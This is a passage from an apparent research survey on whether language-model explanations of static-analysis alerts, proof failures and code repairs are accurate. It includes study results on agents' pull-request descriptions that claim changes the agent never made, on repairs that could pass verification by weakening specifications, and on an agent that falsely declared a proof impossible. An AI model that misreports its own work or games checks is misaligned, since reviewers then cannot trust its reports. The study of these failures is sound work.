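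A gap in a written proof can also be easy to miss when the theorem is true. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4 correctly proved a 2022 olympiad problem in prose, but when Yousefzadeh and colleagues wrote their own formal proof, they saw that the prose had left out a crucial step. A Lean proof that supplies the missing step shows that the theorem is true, but a reader could easily mistake it for confirmation that the prose proof is correct.

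The prose can contain an error while everything in Lean is correct. *FaithSieve* unintentionally gives an example, in which a written proof had reached the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean verified that this is wrong. The paper then says that adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 24, so a is really 4/5. But the right side should be 20 + 28 = 48, which makes a 8/5. The Lean theorem states only that a is not 4/3, which is true whether a is 4/5 or 8/5. Lean would have exposed the error only if someone had also tried to use it to prove that a = 4/5.

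## How accurate are explanations of static-analysis alerts?

People who ask a language model to explain an alert usually want to know whether the program really has a bug, which the alert does not establish. The explanation therefore tends to go beyond what the tool reported, either treating the alert as a real bug or dismissing it as a false alarm.

### One bad run or none at all

Confirming an alert takes a single run that triggers the error. For the alert about the array element a[x − 1], a run in which a caller passes x = 0 is enough. Dismissing it means claiming that no such run exists. If E(r) means that run r triggers the error, the two claims are:

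confirmed: ∃r E(r)

dismissed: ∀r ¬E(r)

Suppose a model reads three callers and finds that each one checks x first. This shows that those three are safe, but the explanation "callers always check x" also covers callers the model may not have read.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, describe a bug in an Android audio driver that shows how convincing a wrong dismissal can be. In simplified form, the code is:

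```
int items[16];
if (value > 16)              // value has 64 bits and comes from the user
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;               // n has only 32 bits
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = ...;
```

The analyser correctly warned that the last line might write past the end of the array. The check rejects values above 16 but lets negative values through, and the conversion to 32 bits then discards the upper half of the number. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17, so the loop writes to `items[16]`, which doesn't exist. A plausible explanation such as "The check rejects any value above 16, so the loop never goes past `items[15]`" would wrongly dismiss the warning. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug, although the vendor had issued a patch for it.

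A wrong dismissal is also harder to correct than a wrong confirmation. A developer who investigates a false alarm loses time but may find the check that makes the code safe. Once someone dismisses a real bug, developers have little reason to look at it again.

### Explaining every alert as a vulnerability

Tools that only explain alerts are prone to the opposite error. SAFE, a plugin for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA, uses an ordinary analyser to detect problems and a language model to explain each alert. Its developers, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IEM, report two experiments. In the first, described in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether reported vulnerabilities were real. Each judged five alerts with explanations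 from a GPT-4 prototype and five with the ordinary messages of Qodana, a commercial analyser.

Participants found the prototype clearer, rating it 4.45 on a six-point scale compared with 3.45 for Qodana, and 13 of the 20 preferred it. Their judgements were no more accurate:

| Group | Correct with the prototype | Correct with Qodana |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the prototype first (10 people) | 52% | 56% |
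| Saw Qodana first (10 people) | 30% | 24% |

The researchers attribute the large gap between the groups to the order of the tools. With ten people in each group, the gap could also come from chance differences between the participants. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, so the experiment mainly shows that people can find an explanation clear and still not know whether the alert is real.

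Some of the explanations also presented false alarms as real vulnerabilities, and the same problem appeared in a later version of SAFE. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025), four security trainers rated explanations by GPT-4o. They rated all of them at least "good" for being free of hallucinations, and 90% at least "good" for accuracy. Yet the researchers noticed that even explanations of false alarms implied that the code was vulnerable.

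These findings are compatible because "accuracy" here meant capturing the original warning and the meaning of the code. An explanation of a false alarm can do both while wrongly treating the alarm as real.

The prompt made this error likely. The researchers asked the model to explain "the vulnerability detected in the code snippet", labelled the flagged line "Line with vulnerability", and requested a cause, consequences and a remedy. They never asked whether the alert was right. They suggest having the model validate each alert first, but GPT-4o would have done this poorly. When it looked for vulnerabilities in the same test suite without an analyser, it found nearly all of them, but 41% of the programs it classified as vulnerable were safe. For GPT-5, the figure was 22%.

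### Reading the repository and the rule

The prototype gave the model only the warning, a code snippet and some surrounding context. In the redesigned SAFE, the model must first look up the definition of the rule that triggered the warning. It then reads the flagged code and both ends of the reported data flow, the route untrusted input takes to a dangerous operation. It can also search the rest of the project before it writes anything.

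In the second experiment, 24 participants compared this version with its predecessor. They worked on a Java web application that Fraunhofer uses for security training and has never published, so the models are unlikely to have seen its code. With each version, participants had 15 minutes to work through a different set of five alerts, deciding whether each alert was real and proposing a fix. One set contained two real vulnerabilities and the other contained three. The remaining alerts were false alarms.

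With the old version, 19% of the proposed fixes for real vulnerabilities were correct, compared with 41% with the new one. In a statistical model of the full quality ratings, the odds of a better fix were 2.6 times as high with the new version, but the 95% confidence interval (0.93 to 7.09) narrowly includes 1, which would mean no difference. The result is promising but not conclusive. It also covers only real vulnerabilities, where an explanation can correctly assume that the alert is right.

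In triage, where participants decided whether an alert was real, average accuracy was 46% with the old version and 53% with the new one. Johnson and colleagues call this result uninformative and warn against reading it as evidence that the two versions are equally good. Participants took a median of 3.5 minutes per alert, so five alerts needed more than the 15 minutes allowed, and most people reached only two or three. The study recorded 124 of a possible 240 decisions. Someone who judges two alerts can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so individual scores were very noisy.

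With about 62 independent decisions per version, a rough estimate of the margin of error on the difference would be 18 percentage points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 25. The choice of alerts mattered more than the version, since participants judged 41% of one set correctly and 64% of the other.

Trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale. In interviews, participants said that links to the code helped them find and understand the problem, but they based their trust on their own reading of the code. The small change in trust may be good, because half of the ten alerts were false and participants who simply trusted the tool's assessment more would have made more mistakes.

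The experiment can't show whether reading the repository caused the better fixes, because the new version also had a different layout and shorter explanations. The researchers didn't measure how often this version still presented false alarms as real. That risk remains because the model is allowed to explain the analyser's verdict but not to form its own. It must also include a sentence on what an attacker gains and a scenario for the attack, neither of which it can write truthfully for a false alarm.

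### Should the model dismiss alerts?

One remedy is to have a model remove the false alarms before anyone explains them. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, using 433 alerts at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Methods that combined a model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. They cost at most 12 cents per alert, while developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check one by hand.

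These results are impressive, but they were judged against labels from Tencent's developers and code reviewers. If those people had dismissed a bug like the one in the audio driver, it would have been labeled a false alarm, and a model that also dismissed it would have been marked correct.

EVIDENT, the system that Li and colleagues built, takes the decision away from the model. The model writes a *harness*, a small C program that sets up the conditions the flagged code needs and then calls that code. Eva, the Frama-C analyser, then examines the harness, computing sets of values that include every value that can occur when the program runs. Because the harness covers only a small part of the kernel, Eva can analyse it far more precisely than would be practical for the whole kernel.

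This creates a new way to hide a bug. For the audio driver, the model might assume that the user's value lies between 0 and 16, as it does in normal use, and write that range into the harness. Eva would correctly find no error in the harness, and the bug would remain in the driver. EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover the full range of their type and makes three checks:

- The harness has not narrowed an input before calling the driver's code.
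- Eva reaches the flagged operation.
- The harness does not skip part of the data flow that the original analyser reported.

If a check fails, the model can try to repair the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the alert only if all three checks pass and Eva rules out the error.

### How a more accurate filter can miss more bugs

The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 alerts from Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They compared it with two systems in which the model makes the final decision: BugLens, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They also ran Codex with an instruction to be especially careful not to dismiss real bugs. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the results were:

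| Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | 127 | 14 (35%) | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 (45%) | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to be careful | 123 | 11 (27.5%) | 76.0% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

EVIDENT was the only one of the four methods that kept every real bug, but it had the lowest accuracy. This was possible because four-fifths of the alerts in the test were false alarms. Compared with EVIDENT, BugLens correctly dismissed 25 more false alarms but wrongly dismissed 14 real bugs. That is a net gain of 11 correct decisions in 200, or 5.5 percentage points of accuracy. Dismissing every alert would be 80% accurate, which is higher than any of the four methods.

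Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed bug and an unnecessary check. If a missed bug is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an unnecessary check (25 divided by 14), EVIDENT is the better choice. Checking the 25 extra false alarms at Tencent's 10 to 20 minutes per alert would take four to eight hours, which is worth spending to catch 14 more bugs in an operating system.

EVIDENT also kept all 40 bugs with three other models, though it dismissed fewer false alarms with them. This is strong evidence for the approach, but it could still miss real bugs. Even if the 40 bugs were a random sample, finding no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. But 39 of them came from the same analyser and two groups of drivers. The researchers had also debugged the three checks on these 200 alerts, although with a different model.

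A further test suggests that the weak point is deciding whether an alert is a real bug. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 the finished harnesses and Eva's results and let it make that decision. It dismissed four real bugs that Eva had flagged, three of them because it misunderstood how C handles integers. It also dismissed slightly fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did.

When EVIDENT dismisses an alert, it provides a harness and an analysis that other people can inspect and rerun. Its `still_a_bug` label means only that Eva finished its analysis without ruling out the error. With GPT-5.5, 57 of the 97 alerts with this label were false alarms, so explanations that described these alerts as real bugs would be wrong more than half the time.

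### Which false claims do models check?

Analysers can also err in the other direction and report that code is safe when it isn't. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models treat both kinds of error. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a vulnerability and one with the vulnerability fixed, and asked models whether each function was vulnerable. Each model saw the same function with different notes from an analyser:

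- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the code that the fix affected
- only true notes about other code
- a *false assurance*, which claims that the vulnerable function contains the missing check
- a *false alarm*, which claims that the fixed function lacks a check it has

A false assurance might be a note that line 12 checks for negative values when that line contains only `return -1;`. A model could refute the note by reading the line.

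Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points for the two models tested, which could easily be chance. Notes about the relevant code had a slightly larger effect, which could also be chance, and notes about other code had no effect.

DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` found 75% of the vulnerabilities when given true notes about the relevant code, but 64% when given false assurances about the same code. Four of seven models tested later fell by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. For `deepseek-chat`, they raised the share of fixed functions it correctly called safe from 67% to 79%.

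Some models call almost everything vulnerable, so a false alarm can hardly change their answers. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the answers towards what the note claimed:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers fixed ones. The result would be 0 if models followed both kinds of false note equally. Across the seven later models, the result averaged 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances moved answers 11 points towards "safe", but false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable".

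The likely reason is that a model looks for a check when told it is missing, and finds it, but doesn't look when told the check exists. By a conservative count, `deepseek-chat` disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When explicitly asked to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually spot false assurances but often didn't check for them unless asked.

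But in the same test it also "refuted" 45% of the true warnings, so part of its success with false alarms may come from a general tendency to reject warnings.

Rewording assurances in the notes as claims to verify raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but on new functions the gain was only about 8 points and could have been due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate call worked better. It added 12 points for `deepseek-chat` on functions it had not seen before, but the gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

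The study covers short functions in isolation, with notes from an analyser that the researchers wrote. A reader could refute every false alarm from the function shown. But an alert about a[x − 1] may be false only because of something in another file, which a model would miss if it looked for a check only in the function. The models also had to give a verdict, whereas SAFE's models, under its early prompts, only had to explain a vulnerability. These differences may be why the models in this study often disputed false alarms and SAFE's models accepted them.

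### When the alert is true of the code but wrong for the task

Models can also act on an alert they should ignore. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the analyser Semgrep while models wrote Python programs. Whenever an alert appeared, their system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue.

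One set of tasks required a web server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which makes it reachable from other machines. A Semgrep rule flags this setting because it can expose a server by accident. The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. The alert appeared in 83 cases where the model had written a working program without the analyser. The models removed the required setting in 79 of those cases, and two of the three models removed it every time.

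A model that follows this alert typically makes the server reachable only from the machine it runs on. This can look like a security improvement because attackers can't reach the server, but other users can't reach it either. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of programs that the researchers' test attacks could exploit fell from 32% to 22% under this method, but the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%.

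All 83 cases involve the same rule, and some are repeated runs of the same task, so the 95% is not a general compliance rate. Two of the models, from the Qwen2.5 family, are also much less capable than the best current models. For another rule, which flags requests to web addresses that users supply, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53% of cases. This was often right, because many of those tasks called for such requests.

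This compliance is consistent with Liu and Gao's finding that models often dispute false alarms. The false alarms in that study misdescribed the code, so models could recognize them by reading it. The alert about 0.0.0.0 describes the code correctly, and only the task description, which the models were given, shows that the setting is intentional.

### Explaining an alert that may be wrong

What an explainer needs to see therefore depends on why the alert is wrong:

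| Why the alert is wrong | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The function already contains a check. | The code returns early if x is below 1. | The function itself |
| The rest of the program prevents the error. | Every caller passes an x of at least 1. | All the callers |
| The flagged code never runs. | A build setting switches the feature off. | The build configuration |
| The flagged behaviour is intended. | The server has to accept outside connections. | The specification |

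In one case from the EVIDENT study, the source code contained two versions of a function, one returning true and the other false. The kernel's build configuration selected the version that returned false, so the flagged branch could never run. A model that saw only the source could easily describe how an attacker would reach that branch.

Giving the model more material helps only if the prompt allows it to conclude that the alert is wrong. A request to "explain this vulnerability" assumes that the vulnerability is real, and so does a format that requires an attack scenario. Asking "Is this a false alarm?" avoids that assumption but encourages the kind of dismissal that made BugLens and Codex miss between 11 and 18 real bugs.

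An explanation can avoid both errors by stating what the analyser could not prove and which code the model has checked. For the array example, it might read: "The analyser could not show that x is at least 1. If a caller passes 0, the program reads the element before the start of the array. The two callers in this file always pass at least 1, but I have not checked callers in other files."

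## Does a successful repair show that the explanation was right?

Because repairs are easier to check than diagnoses, researchers often report repair rates and treat a high rate as a sign that the model understood the failures. The more often repairs work after a wrong diagnosis, the weaker that sign is.

### Right and wrong diagnoses, working and failing fixes

The `Pred` method returns x − 1, requires x ≥ 0 and must not return a negative number. These four replies about it cover every combination:

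| Reply | Diagnosis | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| "The precondition lets 0 through. Require x ≥ 1." | Right | Works |
| "The precondition lets 0 through. Replace x ≥ 0 with x ≠ 0." | Right | Fails, because x = −5 now meets the precondition |
| "`int` is unsigned, so 0 − 1 overflows. Require x ≥ 1." | Wrong, because Dafny's integers can be negative and have no size limit | Works |
| "x may be negative. Require x ≥ 0." | Wrong | Fails |

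A programmer who follows the advice about unsigned integers sees the check pass and has no reason to doubt the explanation. Believing the false explanation may not cause problems until the next method.

A fix can also work by hiding the symptom. Suppose the countdown register drops below 0 because a stop signal never arrives. If an engineer keeps the register from going below 0, the property holds, but the signal is still missing. Weakening the postcondition of `Pred` to −1 ≤ y has a similar effect. And a patch can silence an alert that was a false alarm.

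Trial and error is another route to a working fix. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a success on the odds that the diagnosis is right:

odds after success = odds before × P(fix works | right diagnosis) / P(fix works | wrong diagnosis)

Suppose half of a model's diagnoses are right, and its fixes work 80% of the time after a right diagnosis and 60% of the time after a wrong one. A working fix then raises the probability that the diagnosis is right from 50% to only 57%. If the model gets five independent tries with the same diagnosis, at least one fix works over 98% of the time whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so a success raises that probability to just above 50%. This may partly explain why the flat-trace method in the FVDebug study diagnosed failures so poorly but still repaired most designs within five tries.

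### Studies that graded the explanations

Few studies have measured both repairs and explanations. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Based Explainable Fault Localization* (Kang, An and Yoo, 2023) is an early one. Its system, AutoFL, gave GPT-3.5 a failing test and let it look up code before it explained the bug and named the faulty methods. Two of the researchers graded 300 explanations of 60 bugs in Java programs. They found that 20% of the explanations accurately described the cause, and 26% contained at least one false statement. More than 40% described the test and the code without further analysis.

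One explanation traced the right chain of method calls to the bug but recommended the wrong fix, so a diagnosis can be right even when the repair fails.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 write patches from each explanation, and counted how many made at least one failing test pass. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, patch success had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the accuracy of the explanation, and 0.49 with whether the model had named the right method. A working patch was therefore better evidence that the model had named the right method than that it had explained the bug correctly. A likely reason is that the patch-writing model also received the code of the suspected methods, so it could find the bug there without a good explanation.

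Only 55 explanations led to a patch that helped at all, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the correlations may differ today.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, tested a system called AutoSD that has to support its explanations with experiments. The model generates a hypothesis about the bug, runs a debugger to test it, draws a conclusion and then writes a patch. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the debugger's results with ones the model made up. On 200 small Python bugs, 73% of runs with the real debugger produced a patch that passed all the tests, compared with 63% of runs with invented results.

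A patch was only about 1.2 times as likely to pass when its explanation rested on real observations as when it rested on invented ones. This isn't the exact likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule, because some of the invented results may have been correct guesses and a real observation can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. But the comparison does show how often a patch can pass when the evidence in its explanation is invented.

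In another case, AutoSD tried to inspect a line that the failing test never reached. It then began attributing the failure to the test itself, and finally wrote a patch that had little to do with its explanation. The patch passed the test but was wrong. Among the 20 students and developers who reviewed AutoSD's patches, those who saw this explanation judged the patch more accurately than those who didn't, perhaps because the weak reasoning made them suspicious.

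Few studies graded the explanations. *Demystifying Faulty Code with LLM* (2024) notes that two earlier studies of bug-finding with language models had not evaluated them, possibly because no dataset recorded why each piece of code was faulty. More recent scores are much higher. In *Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025), 59 of 65 explanations were correct for one set of student programs, and 52 of 55 for another. But a single author did the grading, and the sample excluded cases where the tool did not rank the faulty lines among its top five candidates. The results therefore show how often the tool correctly explains a fault it has already found, which is easier than explaining an unknown fault.

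### Explanations written with the answer in view

*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) describes APRIL, the largest dataset of explained failures for Lean proofs. It contains about 260,000 failing proofs, which the researchers made by damaging 39,492 correct ones. In 60% of the failing proofs, they replaced one theorem with a similar one, and in 24% they replaced one to three tactics. For the rest, they deleted one or more lines, had DeepSeek-V3 try to fill the gap, and kept the attempts that Lean rejected.

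DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the explanations. Its prompt included a "cheatsheet" with the intended version of any swapped theorem or tactic. These swaps make up 83% of the dataset. Models trained on the data receive only the failing proof, the line where the error occurred, the proof state and Lean's error message.

Suppose a correct proof uses `nlinarith` to show that 0 ≤ x·x, and the researchers replace it with `linarith`. Lean reports that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction. The model that writes the explanation is given the original tactic, and its prompt requires the suggested fix to begin with "Replace", followed by the wrong tactic and the intended one. The researchers' change explains the error, but a user could also fix the proof by keeping `linarith` and supplying the fact that squares are not negative. Lean's output doesn't show that either repair is better.

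The planted change can be further from the error Lean reports, since a swapped theorem may cause an error many lines later. If the researchers swapped several tactics, Lean's message may concern only the first failure, but the prompt required the writer to explain them all. In such cases the explanation describes how the proof was damaged, which is more than Lean reported. A model trained to produce such explanations learns to state what the original proof was, though it can only guess.

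The prompts for deleted lines are stricter and tell the writer to use only the failing proof, the proof state and the error. But according to the paper's main text, the writer saw the original proof for every example. Wang and colleagues report no human review of the explanations and no measure of their accuracy.

They did measure repairs. The models had one attempt at each of 1,835 failing proofs, and a repair counted as successful if it compiled:

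| Model | Trained on repairs only | Trained on repairs and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.2% | 27.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 36.7% | 34.6% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 36.9% | 31.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-4B repaired only 1.1% of the proofs, so training on the dataset clearly improves repair. But all three models did slightly worse when they also had to explain the failure. The researchers consider this drop acceptable in exchange for explanations that people can read. The comparison also shows that these models could learn to repair proofs without learning to give any diagnosis.

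To show that the explanations were useful, the researchers gave them to DeepSeek along with the failing proofs. DeepSeek repaired 29% of the proofs with explanations from the trained Qwen model and 4% with explanations from the untrained one.

This is weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. The paper doesn't specify whether DeepSeek also received the suggested fix. If it did, it may have simply followed an instruction such as "Replace `linarith` with `nlinarith`". The trained Qwen model could already repair 27.4% of the proofs in the main test, so DeepSeek may have added very little. The researchers say the combination beat either model alone, but they give no figure for DeepSeek without an explanation. The untrained model's explanations may also have misled DeepSeek, in which case the gap would overstate the benefit of good explanations. A better test would withhold the fix, include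 DeepSeek's unaided score, and have experts grade the explanations.

### Counterexamples that guide a repair

Counterexamples allow a stricter test because a program can check them separately from the repair. In *ExVerus* (2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues have a language model propose counterexamples for failed proofs in Verus, a Rust verifier that normally provides none.

One of their examples is a function that finds the largest number in an array. Verus reports that a loop invariant doesn't hold at the end of the loop body. Verus's query to the solver is 7,083 lines long, and the solver returns "unknown". The model instead writes a short script that queries the solver about an array of two elements. The result is the array [−1, −1] with i = 1 and max = 0. The program could never reach this state, because 0 isn't in the array, but the state shows that the invariants are too weak to rule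 it out.

ExVerus validates counterexamples to loop invariants in three steps:

1. It copies the loop body into a separate function.
2. It turns the invariants into assertions before and after the loop body.
3. It sets the variables to the proposed values and runs Verus.

If Verus reported that the loop doesn't preserve an invariant, the values must pass the assertions before the loop body and fail one after it. If it reported that an invariant fails before the loop starts, the values must fail the first set of assertions.

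The validation confirms that the counterexample's values break the invariant, but not that the program can reach them. A language model classifies them as reachable or unreachable, and the validation does not check the resulting diagnosis. If the model classifies them as reachable, it treats the invariant as wrong and replaces it. Otherwise, it treats the invariants as too weak and strengthens them.

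On 146 programs from a standard benchmark, the average success rates over five models were:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Error messages only | 65.1% |
| Counterexamples, without validation or specialised repair prompts | 66.0% |
| Full ExVerus system | 71.7% |

Counterexamples alone made almost no difference here. The researchers removed validation and the specialised repair prompts together, so the comparison can't show how much validation adds by itself.

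A second experiment comes closer to testing whether a successful repair is evidence that the explanation was right. The researchers took 187 proofs that each had one faulty invariant and generated several candidate repairs. A repair "blocks" a counterexample if the proposed values no longer trigger the failure.

| Candidate repairs | Total | Accepted by Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at least one counterexample | 245 | 158 (64%) |
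| Blocked none | 83 | 32 (39%) |

Blocking a counterexample clearly made success more likely, but 32 of the repairs that blocked none (39%) also worked. A proof that Verus accepts can't have a genuine counterexample, so in these cases either the repair wasn't based on a sound counterexample or the blocking check was wrong. Another 87 repairs blocked a counterexample and still failed.

In these counts, 75% of all 328 repairs had blocked a counterexample, compared with 83% of the accepted ones. When the system used only one counterexample per proof, the figures were 61% and 82%, so acceptance was stronger evidence that a repair had blocked one. In both versions, nearly one in five accepted repairs had not blocked any.

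A repair can be much stronger evidence against an explanation than for one, because a single working repair refutes the claim that no repair exists. In a 4,179-line proof about software that manages computer clusters, a coding agent spent more than 16 minutes on a failure and concluded that "this proof cannot be completed with the given set of axioms". After the researchers told it to construct a counterexample and look for the root cause, the agent completed the proof by adding a small helper lemma.

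### Training for useful counterexamples instead of true ones

TopoVerus, a later system by some of the same researchers, drops the validation step. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a counterexample, a repair plan and then a repaired proof. The training rewards proofs that Verus accepts, the right format and a sensible order of invariants, but not whether the counterexamples are true. The researchers acknowledge that the model may invent imprecise traces. As with APRIL, the model that wrote the first training examples had seen the correct proof.

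In TopoVerus, a separate program rejects any repair that changes the executable code or the specification, so the model can't pass by weakening what it has to prove. This matters because a specification can be so weak that verification is easy. ExVerus found many programs with such weak specifications in one translated set and had to filter them out.

TopoVerus solved 61.6% of 471 problems with one chain of up to ten repair attempts, compared with 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the gain came from the counterexample format. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained to write counterexamples solved 50.5%, while one trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 39.3%.

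One published example shows that a false counterexample can still be useful. A function returns the cube of each number in a list, and Verus warns of a possible overflow. As a counterexample, TopoVerus gives the list [10, 20, 30], with the loop at the first element. But the cube of 10 is 1,000, which doesn't overflow. A real counterexample to the property Verus was checking would need a number such as 2,000, whose cube exceeds the 32-bit limit of about 2.1 billion. The function's precondition forbids such numbers, but the loop invariants don't repeat that restriction. TopoVerus correctly identifies this omission and recommends the right fix.

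Sun and colleagues also tested whether the counterexamples help other models. They took 118 hard failures and kept the program and error message the same, changing only the diagnostic text:

| Repair model | With ordinary reasoning | With TopoVerus counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 11.9% (14 of 118) | 19.5% (23) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4% (37) | 39.0% (46) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13.6% (16) | 15.3% (18) |

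The paper's headline improvement of 64.3% is DeepSeek's relative gain, which amounts to nine more repairs. This design is better than the DeepSeek test with APRIL because both columns come from trained models and the case counts are clear. But the counterexample text can include the repair. In the cube example, it ends by advising the programmer to add the missing bounds as loop invariants. The other models may have benefited more from that advice than from the failing state.

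### Do coding agents describe their own changes accurately?

After a repair, a coding agent usually summarizes what it changed. Reviewers can check this summary against the code, much as they can check a content claim against a counterexample.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes that an agent submits for review. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

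s = 0.3 · s_scope + 0.4 · s_files + 0.3 · s_task

s_scope measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, s_files measures whether the agent modified the types of file it mentions, and s_task measures whether the wording fits the type of task. Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below 0.61, the threshold for a clear mismatch.

The true rate could be quite different, because the score is a rough measure. In a sample of 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it caught 55% of the clear mismatches, and 26% of its warnings were wrong. It would also miss most subtle errors. For example, a description that gives the wrong reason for a change to the right file could get a perfect score.

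The researchers classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed a change that the agent hadn't made. In another 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 19% it was generic or unfinished. Rates of clear mismatch ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. All these pull requests predate 2026, so the rates may differ for current agents.

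Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had 3.4% of those accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the others. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first whether a pull request contains any code, so some of the rejected ones may have had none. Projects still accepted about 115 changes with descriptions rated clearly wrong by the score.

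Two other studies were more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to the changes they described. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits (the separate steps of a change) better than people did, but were worse at summarising a whole pull request.

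Both studies measured how similar the texts were instead of checking each claim. By such measures, "now requires x ≥ 0" and "now requires x ≥ 1" are almost the same. Gong's team also tried using one to detect mismatches. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its warnings in the hand-labelled sample were right.

An accurate summary of a change doesn't show whether the agent diagnosed the failure correctly. For example, "Changed the precondition of `Pred` from x ≥ 0 to x ≥ 1" matches the code whether the agent noticed that the old precondition allowed 0 or mistakenly believed that `int` was unsigned.

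## Do readers notice when a fluent explanation is wrong?

Once a repair works, a wrong diagnosis goes uncorrected unless the reader notices it. Most studies of whether readers notice wrong explanations use exam problems and trivia questions. A few involve programmers, and hardly any involve verifier output.

### Judging answers without being able to check them

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026) reports an experiment on people who had to decide whether to believe answers they couldn't easily check. Researchers at Arizona State University gave high-school graduates problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but rarely enough to solve the problem.

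Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Every correct judgement earned 25 cents. There were five groups of 25 people, which differed in what they saw besides the problem:

- only the answer
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that it was right
- the answer and arguments for and against it
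- the answer and R1's reasoning trace, the long text that the model generates before answering
- the answer and a short summary of that trace

The main measure was *false trust*, the share of the answers a reader accepts that are in fact wrong. A reader who acts on explanations may care more about how many of the wrong answers get through. Since half of the answers were wrong, this follows from the published figures:

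share of wrong answers accepted = share of all answers accepted × false trust / 0.5

For the one-sided explanation, this is 0.660 × 0.439 / 0.5, or 58%.

| What readers saw | Answers accepted | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
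| For and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 57.5% |

(The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix and agree with the acceptance rates. Those in the main text differ by up to 1.3 points.)

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and no group exceeded 61%. Readers who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the differences are small for an experiment of this size. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers. (The percentages fit 24 people in two of the groups, not 25.) The margin of error on the difference between two groups is therefore roughly

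1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, and somewhat more if some people are generally more trusting than others. The gap between the one-sided explanation and the arguments for and against is 11 points. The gap between no explanation and the arguments for and against is 7 points, and the gap between no explanation and the one-sided explanation is 4.

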